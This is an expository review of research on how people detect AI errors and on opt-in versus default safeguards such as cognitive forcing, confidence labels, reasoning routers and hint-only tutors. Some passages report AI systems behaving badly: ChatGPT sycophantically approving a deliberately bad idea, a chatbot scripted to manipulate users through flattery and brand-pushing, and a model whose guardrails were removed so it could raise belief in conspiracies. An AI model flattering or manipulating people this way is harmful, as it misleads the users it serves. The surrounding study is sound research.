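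For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. Roughly 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions against sycophancy. This figure doesn't show what share of users adopt them, because the researchers searched for words related to flattery and agreement, and people who join a forum to talk about ChatGPT are not typical users.

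The posts are more useful as a record of how people noticed the problem. Some fed ChatGPT a deliberately bad business idea and watched it approve. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or changed the framing and found that the answer changed too. One learned to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general instead of hinting that a banana had made them ill. Most of these tests work best for a person who already doubts the answer and has some idea what a good one would look like. (Not everyone who noticed wanted a change, as some users valued the agreeable tone.)

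Interest in control seems to extend well beyond this forum. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. Participants overwhelmingly wanted to know about these instructions and to have meaningful influence over them. But the survey had just explained system prompts to them, and people who want a control may not use it.

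No major AI company appears to have published the share of its users who write custom instructions, open the display of a model's reasoning, or turn on a study mode, in which the assistant guides a student with questions instead of giving the solution. The closest available data are a few figures on the use of ChatGPT's slower reasoning models. The companies could presumably calculate these shares from their own records. Useful figures would separate the share of people who ever use a feature from the share of conversations in which they use it, since a student might need a study mode for homework but not for other questions.

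### Do people check the answers that are wrong?

Nobody should check everything. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking. In the experiment with 308 people, tasks in which participants opened a source took about a minute longer than the others, so take *c* to be one minute. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong and a check catches half of the errors. If a mistake would waste ten minutes, checking saves half a minute on average and isn't worth it. If a mistake would waste three hours, checking saves nine minutes. But if only 0.5% of answers are wrong, even the three-hour mistake no longer justifies a routine check.

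People may therefore not have needed to open many of the links they left unopened in Pew's data. Most of the other figures also date from 2025, and as models improve, it makes sense to check answers to any given kind of question less often. People do seem to check more when the stakes are higher. About 39% of Warren's respondents said important subjects prompt them to check, and Microsoft Research reports that people evaluate AI output more thoroughly when they think more depends on it.

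Judging *p* for a particular answer is harder. In Kelley's survey, 11% of people said they check when something looks suspicious, and several participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also described following their instincts. This works for absurd answers but fails for fluent ones with a single wrong detail, and Kelley and colleagues warn that such mistakes may make up a larger share of errors as models improve.

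In the experiment with 308 people, the researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could test directly whether people can tell which ones need checking. Participants opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones, which is no better than choosing at random. But the questions were unusually tricky, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Without links or explanations, participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. People may be better at choosing what to check when the mistakes are ordinary.

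Even people who opened a source usually got the wrong answer when the AI was wrong. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't open one. If reading the sources caused that whole difference, and everyone had opened them with the same success, the number of errors in these tasks would have fallen by 13%, from about 447 to 388. Most errors would have remained because people who looked at the evidence still accepted the AI's answer or reached another wrong conclusion.

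These comparisons are between answers rather than people, so they don't show whether the people who most need an opt-in safeguard use it. The 189 participants who never opened a source might be careless and error-prone, or they might know enough to manage without one. The same data could help distinguish these possibilities, because everyone also answered four questions for which the AI gave no sources. If the non-clickers did just as well on those questions as the habitual clickers, clicking has little to do with need. If they did much worse, the people who could benefit most from the links are not opening them.

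## Who gains when everyone uses the same safeguard?

Usage records show who opens a fact-check or clicks a link, but not how much everyone else would have gained from doing so. Randomised trials can measure this because researchers give the safeguard to some people who would never have looked for it. In the earlier formula, a trial estimates the average of *b*, the number of errors the safeguard prevents, for everyone instead of only for volunteers.

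The evidence that people who enjoy thinking benefit most from safeguards is weaker than reports of some of the best-known trials suggest. In a few cases, people with serious misconceptions also gained a great deal.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

The standard reference on cognitive forcing is the 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make meals lower in carbohydrates. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose one of about ten ingredients to remove and one of about ten to replace it with. When the simulated AI was wrong, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing one already low in them. Participants who knew a little about food could catch this mistake by looking at the plate.

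Three of the designs used cognitive forcing. One made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. The other two were the 30-second wait and the button that revealed the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of the ordinary designs also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored meals for each.

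Participants chose the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary designs. The forcing designs reduced this to 48%. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On the meals that the AI got wrong, forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by having an AI. Forcing made almost no difference across all meals, so people must have done a little worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that people got about 67% of those meals correct with forcing, compared with 72% with the ordinary designs.

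If those figures are accurate, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong on one question in 20, forcing would cause about four extra mistakes per 100 questions. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and the small loss may be due to chance. But AI systems now make far fewer mistakes on many kinds of question than this simulated one did, so a design that makes people resist suggestions is less useful on those questions than it was in 2021.

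The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, even though the button is optional and the wait is not. The button is an unusual opt-in because participants who don't click it see neither the AI's suggestion nor the explanation. They lose the AI's help but can't be misled by a wrong suggestion, whereas someone who ignores a source link has already read the answer and may be misled by it.

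Buçinca and colleagues also report that participants least liked and trusted the designs that most reduced overreliance. On average, though, participants rated forcing designs only slightly lower than ordinary ones. On a five-point scale, their wish to use the system frequently was 3.62 for forcing designs and 3.78 for ordinary ones, and their trust was 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

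### Do people who enjoy thinking gain more?

Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score on a four-item need-for-cognition questionnaire and concluded that forcing mainly helped the higher-scoring half. The next table shows the results for meals that the AI got wrong. The last column shows how much more the high scorers gained, with a rough 95% margin of error calculated from the published test statistics.

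| | High scorers: ordinary → forcing | Low scorers: ordinary → forcing | Extra gain for high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% | 7 points (± 21) |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% | 4 points (± 15) |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% | 6 points (± 8) |

The conclusion that the two groups differ is based on high scorers improving significantly on all three measures and low scorers on only one. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference between them. Buçinca and colleagues report no test of that difference, and the margins of error are wide enough that there may be none.

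The first row also complicates the idea that high scorers need forcing less. With the ordinary designs, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient much more often than low scorers did. Low scorers were still no better at finding the right one, because they made more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%). Forcing removed about 26% of overreliance in both groups, and high scorers gained more in percentage points because they had more overreliance to remove. High scorers needed forcing more if need means errors caused by trusting the AI, but low scorers needed it more if all errors count, since they found the best replacement for only 23% of all meals, compared with 44% for high scorers.

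High scorers trusted the system less with forcing (3.56, against 3.89 without it) and were less keen to use it (3.44 against 3.75), while low scorers' ratings barely changed. If a company made forcing optional, the people who enjoy thinking might be the first to switch it off, even though they needed it in this experiment. They could reasonably feel that they don't need a machine to make them think.

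*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), a study of learning, provides better evidence that need for cognition matters. In its experiments, people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, was relevant to three questions. Participants answered one to show what they already knew, one with help, and one to show what they had learned. The scores below are roughly the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect score.

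| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Learning | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own decision first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved people's immediate decisions, but people learned more than they did from simple feedback only when they received an explanation without a recommendation. They were told, for instance, that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out which meal that favoured. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this experiment with new participants and got the same result.

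People high in need for cognition learned more from this design (0.39) than people low in it (0.26), and here the researchers tested the difference directly (p = .02). The groups did not differ detectably when they received ordinary feedback. The low scorers probably still benefited, since 0.26 is well above the 0.14 for simple feedback in the first of these two samples.

These experiments could not measure overreliance because the AI was always right. But deciding first, which was also one of the forcing designs in the 2021 experiment, produced no learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may reduce overreliance by making people think about what they already know, but not making them combine it with the AI's information. If so, it would offer little protection to someone who knows almost nothing about the subject.

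### How much work does the user have to do?

People who enjoy thinking don't always do better with extra information than people who don't. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and the rest saw a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation, such as a description of what would have to change for the AI to reach the opposite decision. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, those high and low in need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) were about equally accurate and found the work about equally demanding. Both groups also said they relied on the applicant's details first and the explanation second.

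Cau and Spano had suspected that differences appear mainly when people have to do something to benefit from the help. They cite two experiments on music recommendations in which need for cognition affected how people responded to explanations they had to open, but not to explanations that were always visible. The loan results also fit this idea, but they are weak support. The explanations did not clearly improve accuracy, and if a safeguard does little for anyone, one group can't gain much more from it than another.

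An alternative is to give different people different help. In two experiments published in 2024, with 316 and 964 participants, Buçinca and colleagues used a program to choose the support for each exercise prescription: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. The program had learned from earlier participants which option worked best, given the person's need for cognition, their previous answers and whether the AI was right.

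When the program was set up to promote accurate decisions, people both high and low in need for cognition decided accurately more often than with the fixed forms of support. When it was set up to promote learning, it beat the accuracy version only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. So the gap that Gajos and Mamykina found isn't inevitable. But the program had an advantage that no real product has, because it had data on which AI recommendations were wrong and could withhold them.

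### Newer trials on writing, chatting and checking facts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to office work than the single decision of choosing an ingredient. In their study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. The five tasks included summarising a news article and tidying up the minutes of a meeting, and the researchers had planted a mistake in three of the plans. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to imagine what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

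People who were asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who were asked "what if" questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The trial therefore suggests that some questions work better than others, but it doesn't establish that asking a question is better than asking none.

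Ghosh and colleagues also analysed accuracy with a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants, but its results contradict the raw figures. The model ranks the four groups in the opposite order and implies that people judged the flawed drafts more accurately than the sound ones, when they actually judged them less accurately. This would happen if the model had been set up to predict wrong verdicts instead of right ones. If it was, asking about assumptions roughly doubled the odds of a correct verdict compared with the control group, and people high in actively open-minded thinking also did better. If the model is correct as published, both conclusions are reversed.

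The same study includes one of the few results on experience with AI. People more familiar with AI tools were less likely to change their minds about a draft between their first and final verdicts. They may have been overconfident, or they may have been right the first time. The analysis doesn't show whether the questions helped them less.

The ratings were also less discouraging than in 2021. People found the question about assumptions, which had the best raw results, the least mentally demanding, so an effective safeguard may not have to be unpleasant. But people's opinions of a safeguard are still a poor guide to whether it works. They rated the combination of both questions the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

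In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 Americans planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or pushing a particular brand. Without protection, people chose what the chatbot was steering them towards 71.7% of the time. A separate program that displayed a warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to think further by writing a reply to the warning, their choices did not differ detectably from those of people with no protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the written reply could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

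People who were better at recognising misinformation reported more of the chatbot's tricks (a correlation of .19), but they followed its steering about as often as everyone else. People who received plain warnings resisted more often, though they reported no greater awareness of manipulation. At least in this experiment, skill at spotting tricks was not enough to protect people, and the warnings could work without it. A safeguard like this might therefore help people who would never think to ask for it.

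Putting evidence beside a claim also reduces the work of checking it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where two documents were one click away, about 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only 3 of the 208 never opened any. In the earlier experiment with links to outside websites, most people never opened one. Making evidence easy to reach seems to shrink the difference between people who check and people who don't, though the two experiments also set different tasks.

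It is less clear whether the evidence prevented errors. People accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could often tell the difference. But every group had evidence, so we don't know how well people would have done without it. The AI's written explanations also reduced the share of people who opened every document from 83% to about 56%.

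### The same advice in three places

Almost all of these participants took part online, paid or as volunteers, and people who do that are used to reading instructions on a screen. A trial of media-literacy tips shows how much this can matter. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people in the United States and India short tips, modelled on a Facebook campaign, for spotting false news and asked them to judge the accuracy of headlines.

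| Sample | People in the first survey | Improvement in telling mainstream from false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| United States, nationally representative | about 4,900 | 26.5% |
| India, online and highly educated | about 3,300 | 17.5% |
| India, face to face in a largely rural area | about 3,700 | none detected |

In the United States, the tips reduced the share of people who rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate from 32% to 24%. They also made people slightly more doubtful of mainstream news, but the effect on false news was larger. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the United States, but not in India.

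The rural sample was larger than the online Indian one, so its size alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Education is an obvious explanation, but the two groups also differed in survey method and social media use, and the trial doesn't show which difference was responsible. Advice about online headlines may mean little to people who rarely see any, and they may also need it less, at least until they get a smartphone. The trial is still good evidence that results from educated internet users don't necessarily apply to everyone.

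Rural Indians aren't necessarily hard to help. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) report a trial with about 13,500 school pupils in villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Four months of classes made the pupils better at distinguishing true from false information, and the improvement lasted at least four months after the classes ended. A list of tips relies mostly on skill that readers already have, whereas a course is long enough to teach it. But a course also costs far more, and app makers can't switch one on for everybody.

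### Talking to people who believe conspiracy theories

If safeguards only helped people who were already careful, they would do little for someone who believes in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

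The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief also fell among people who held it strongly and considered it important to their identity. About a quarter of the participants who discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it. Most still did, since an average reduction would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, still above the midpoint.

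These believers had a large, specific error to correct, and they gained from a safeguard that left them little to do. They had to explain what they thought, but the AI found the relevant facts and matched them to the reasons they gave. An ordinary fact-check addresses whichever version of the claim its author had in mind, so readers have to work out whether it answers their own version.

Later experiments support the original result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) repeated the conversations with 955 people. Belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a special trust in machines. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026),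 Costello and colleagues removed the guardrails from another OpenAI model and found that its conversations could increase belief in conspiracies about as effectively as reduce it.

All these participants had agreed to join paid research and had no reason to expect an argument. A believer who has to open an app called a "conspiracy checker" might never do so. The trials show that people with a great need can benefit once the conversation starts, but they don't show how many would choose to start one.

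### Why it is hard to establish who gains more

Most trials are just large enough to detect an average benefit. Comparing the benefit between two groups takes many more people. Suppose that *N* people take part, half of them get the safeguard, and scores vary with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is

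2σ / √*N*

If the researchers now divide everyone into two equal halves, such as people high and low in need for cognition, each half contains *N*/2 people. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is

√[(2σ / √(*N*/2))² + (2σ / √(*N*/2))²] = 4σ / √*N*

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so halving this one takes four times as many participants. That is the price of detecting a difference between groups that is as large as the average effect. Such a difference would be extreme, for instance if the safeguard prevented 15 errors per person in one group and 5 in the other. If it prevented 12.5 and 7.5, the difference would be half the average effect, and detecting it would take 16 times as many people. A researcher who needs 200 participants to show that a safeguard works would need 3,200 to show that it works better for one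 half of them.

The 2021 forcing experiment closely matches this arithmetic. Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. The extra reduction for people high in need for cognition was 7 points, with a standard error of about 11. Buçinca and colleagues had 199 participants and would have needed roughly 3,600 for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

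With 199 participants, only a difference of more than about 21 points would have been statistically significant, which is larger than the average effect of forcing. Any significant difference between groups in a trial of this size is therefore likely to be an overestimate. Researchers are also more likely to report a false positive if they compare people by age, education, numeracy and several personality traits, and report whichever comparison is significant.

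The problem is worse when the group is small. If the people with the greatest need make up a tenth of the sample, as the people with the worst news diets did in the NewsGuard trial, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about 11 times as many participants, rather than 4 times as many. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 44 times as many.

Researchers can get more from the same sample by using each person's exact questionnaire score instead of splitting people at the median. A median split treats someone just above the middle like someone at the very top. If scores follow a bell curve and the benefit changes steadily with them, this loses as much information as discarding about a third of the sample. A four-item questionnaire also measures need for cognition imprecisely, which makes real differences look smaller.

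A bigger sample won't help if the people with the greatest need are missing from it. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits, who had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Cau and Spano kept only people who passed all five attention checks. These exclusions sensibly guard against participants who click at random for the money. But some of the people they remove may be confused or careless in the same way when they use an AI assistant at home, and these trials provide no estimate for them.

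## What happens when a safeguard is on by default?

Turning a safeguard on by default removes two of the three obstacles to opt-in safeguards. Users no longer have to suspect an error or find a setting, but they may still gain nothing from the safeguard.

### Why people keep the default

The best-known example of a default's effect is organ donation. In countries where people are donors unless they object, sign-up rates are in the high nineties, but they are far lower where people have to volunteer. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people stay with a preselected option. Changing it takes effort. People may also take it as advice, assuming that whoever chose it had a good reason. And they may come to see it as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss, which usually bothers people more than an equal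 gain pleases them (loss aversion).

If an assistant lists its sources beside every answer by default, a user might keep the list because the off switch is hard to find, because the company seems to think sources matter, or because the screen would feel emptier without it. Users can also keep a bad default for the same reasons. If an assistant defaults to a fast mode, someone who asks it a medical question may assume that the company considers that mode good enough for medical questions.

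Jachimowicz and his co-authors combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, lowered it in two and made no significant difference in ten.

To find out why, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design drew on each of the three reasons. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo, but not when opting out was harder. Effort may still matter, because few of the studies made opting out much harder than ticking a box. The effort required varies more in real systems. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation with a tick and later required a notarised statement, and Meta's old feed setting made people repeat their choice every time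 they reopened the app.

Defaults also have less influence on people who distrust whoever set them. When an AI company turns on a safeguard by default, that choice may therefore have the least influence on users who suspect the company of acting in its own interest.

### How much of the effect is real?

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves them all available. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also reported moderate publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful studies more readily than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for this bias and found an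 average of 0.04. They concluded that no evidence for nudging remained.

Both averages mix very different interventions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that Maier's model also estimates how much the true effects vary between nudges, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.04, roughly 30% of nudges help by more than 0.2 standard deviations and 21% do harm by more than 0.2. Many nudges could therefore work even though the average effect is near zero.

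Replication Index also doubts that so many nudges backfire. About 91% of the published effects are positive, and Maier's model estimates that many negative ones went unpublished, partly because it assumes a symmetrical curve. If most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same even if no negative results were missing. The data can't show which explanation is right. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects in the model average 0.26, but this figure is less useful to a designer, who doesn't know beforehand whether a new nudge will have a positive effect.

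The evidence is stronger for defaults than for nudges as a whole, and even some critics of nudge research make an exception for them. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58, although with only 14 effects the plausible range is 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data for publication bias and found that studies with large effects were more likely to be missing than studies with small ones, but such checks are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

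Default effects could be smaller in practice than in journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who found that nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in academic trials but by only 1.4 points in trials run by two government-linked teams. If default effects shrank in the same proportion, a 27-point effect would become about 4 points. This estimate is rough because the comparison covers many kinds of nudge.

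Even a 4-point rise in uptake could matter. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI users, 40% of skilled users and 5% of the others adopted a tool that halves errors. The table shows what happens if a default raises uptake by the same number of points in both groups.

| Setting | Uptake (skilled / less skilled) | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 40% / 5% | 600 |
| Default adds 4 points | 44% / 9% | 940 |
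| Default adds 27 points | 67% / 32% | 2,895 |

Even with the smaller effect, the default prevents over 50% more errors than the opt-in version, because it nearly doubles uptake in the group that makes most of the errors. Defaults may work better than this for less skilled people. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults and other nudges had more influence on people with less money, numeracy and knowledge of the subject. But the table's figures are again based on the assumption that the extra users benefit as much as volunteers would.

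### Automatic reasoning in ChatGPT

In a rare case, OpenAI turned on something like a safeguard for nearly all ChatGPT users and then withdrew it. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, which makes them slower but better at hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users generally had to select a reasoning model to use one. GPT-5 then became the default for all logged-in users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as "a single auto-switching system". A component called a router sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

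Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, was struck by how few people had used the old menu to upgrade.

These increases can be put on the scale that Jachimowicz and colleagues used for yes-or-no choices, where the size of a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is

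2 arcsin √*p*₂ − 2 arcsin √*p*₁

with angles in radians. The result is about 0.49 for Plus users and at least 0.33 for free users, both below the average default effect of 0.68. That is unsurprising, since the router sent only some questions to a reasoning model. The figures also come from the first days of a heavily publicised launch, with no comparison group, so some people may simply have been trying out the new model.

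The router predicted which questions were difficult, so users no longer had to recognize them themselves. A good router would make the covariance between use and benefit in the earlier formula more positive, because slow reasoning would go to the questions where it prevents the most errors. Altman's figures don't show whether this happened, because they include the number of people who used a reasoning model but not the number of mistakes.

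Many users disliked GPT-5's model router. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, nevertheless thought routing might be the future of AI. According to The Decoder, some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to move expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

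On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions then went to the fast model unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the change was meant "to maximize choice", but these users could already select Thinking by hand, so the change only removed an option.

Press reports suggest other reasons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the decision as a way to save money. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by WIRED, also mentions cost, and cites a source who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. These explanations are compatible, since a slow answer can both cost more to produce and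 annoy the user. The claim about daily users comes from one unnamed source, and nobody has published the size of the drop.

The default kept changing afterwards:

| Date | Free users | Plus and Pro subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Automatic | Automatic, with a manual option |
| December 2025 | Opt-in, through a menu | Automatic switching remains |
| March 2026 | Opt-in, through a menu | Automatic switching moves into a settings menu |
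| August 2026 | Opt-in, with a "Think" button | A slider sets how much the model thinks |

These decisions had some effect even on subscribers who had chosen more reasoning. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it than before.

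The Think button makes slow reasoning easier to find than a menu does, but free users still have to recognise which questions need it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how many of them press the button. In October 2026, it also made slow reasoning less annoying by letting GPT-6 start its answer while still thinking and add further findings later. This shortens the wait, but a reader in a hurry may leave before a correction arrives.

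Slower reasoning is only a partial substitute for an epistemic safeguard. It can reduce mistakes in a calculation, but it gives the user no new way to check the result, and people may choose it to get better code or a longer plan rather than to avoid false beliefs. The slower model is also not always safer. OpenAI originally routed conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, then in October 2025 began sending them to an updated fast model that handled them equally well. Withdrawing the router may therefore have made little difference to those conversations, while leaving free users with less help on hard problems.

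### Links and labels that everyone can see

The router changed the answer without showing the user anything to evaluate. Most other defaults leave more work to the user. They fall into three kinds. Shown defaults, such as source links, labels and disclaimers, appear on the screen for people to use if they choose. Interposed defaults, such as pauses and reminders, interrupt the user. Built-in defaults change the content of the answer.

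Showing a safeguard by default means everyone can find it, but it can still help very few people if most don't use it. Google includes links in its AI summaries by default, yet people in Pew's study clicked one on only about 1% of visits.

A label that gives the model's confidence should take less effort, because the user only has to glance at it. Warren and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment on 5,151 Americans. Each person studied a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the designs contained a correct answer and half a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw source icons or a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the reply.

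Among people who saw a sign of confidence, its level influenced their ratings about as much as the truth did:

| | Average rating of the answer's accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers marked high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked low confidence | 3.62 |

A confidence label helps only if high confidence usually accompanies correct answers. In this experiment, the researchers varied confidence and correctness independently, so the labels were no guide to which answers were right, and a high-confidence label made wrong answers seem more accurate too. If the effects of correctness and the label add up, a perfect label would double the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to 0.3, which is still small on a five-point scale.

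The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by 0.45 points when it was correct and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, with the sharpest drop when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence sign. The type of indicator no longer made a difference. People rated a single screenshot and couldn't open its sources, so the experiment is a better measure of first impressions than of checking.

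Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified its answer, so a label meant to encourage checking would have led that person to skip it.

### Pauses and prompts

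An interposed default gets attention by interrupting. Accuracy prompts, a mild example, ask people to consider whether a headline is accurate before they decide what to share. The headline is often unrelated to the posts they are about to see, and the prompt gives them no new facts. The idea is that people share some false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy, and that a reminder is enough to make them use what they already know.

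Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, combined 20 experiments by their own team, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group, so people who would have intended to share 30 out of 100 false headlines would now intend to share 27. The prompts worked about equally well across education levels, but better for more reflective and more attentive people. A safeguard that is on by default can therefore still help careful people more, because a reminder to think helps most when thinking leads people to the right answer.

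These experiments mostly measured what people said they would share. In 2020, Twitter tried a related idea on its platform. It began asking users who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. That is a large change for one extra message, but people can open an article and still misjudge it, and Twitter didn't report whether they shared fewer false stories.

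Stronger interruptions are harder to justify as a default for every question. The forcing designs in the food experiment reduced overreliance, but participants found them more complex. They also take time. If an assistant made users wait ten seconds before each of 100 answers, five of which were wrong, and the wait prevented one of those errors, users would wait nearly 17 minutes to avoid one mistake. Interruptions take much less time per error prevented when something other than the user can identify where they are needed. If the assistant could pick out ten riskier questions that contained three of the errors, the same rate of success would prevent 0.6 errors for 100 seconds of waiting, or less than three minutes for each error prevented.

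### Changing the answer itself

One of the best tests of a built-in safeguard comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to three ways of practising maths. The first group had only their usual books and notes. The second could also use GPT-4 through an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used the same model with guardrails. It was instructed to give hints instead of full answers, and teachers supplied it with the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem.

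After practising, everyone took an exam without AI.

| Type of help | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with guardrails | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Many students with plain GPT-4 used it to get answers, which helped them during practice but left them worse prepared for the exam. The guardrails largely prevented this harm without students having to find a study mode. But students with the guardrails ended up no better at maths than classmates with no AI, even though they did much better during practice. Developers who judged the app by practice scores would have missed both results.

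The trial compares two complete designs, so it can't show which guardrail mattered. Plain GPT-4 often got these problems wrong, while the tutor had the solutions. Students may have done better because they received hints, because the information was correct, or both. The hints also left more work for the students, so a built-in safeguard that takes no effort to turn on can still require effort to use.

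Other built-in changes require less from users. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in a test with financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's answers contained a factual error about 62% less often than those of the older GPT-5.5 Instant. To get the same reduction from the Think button with the older model, users would have to press it for at least 62% of the questions the model would otherwise get wrong, even if slow reasoning fixed every error it was used on.

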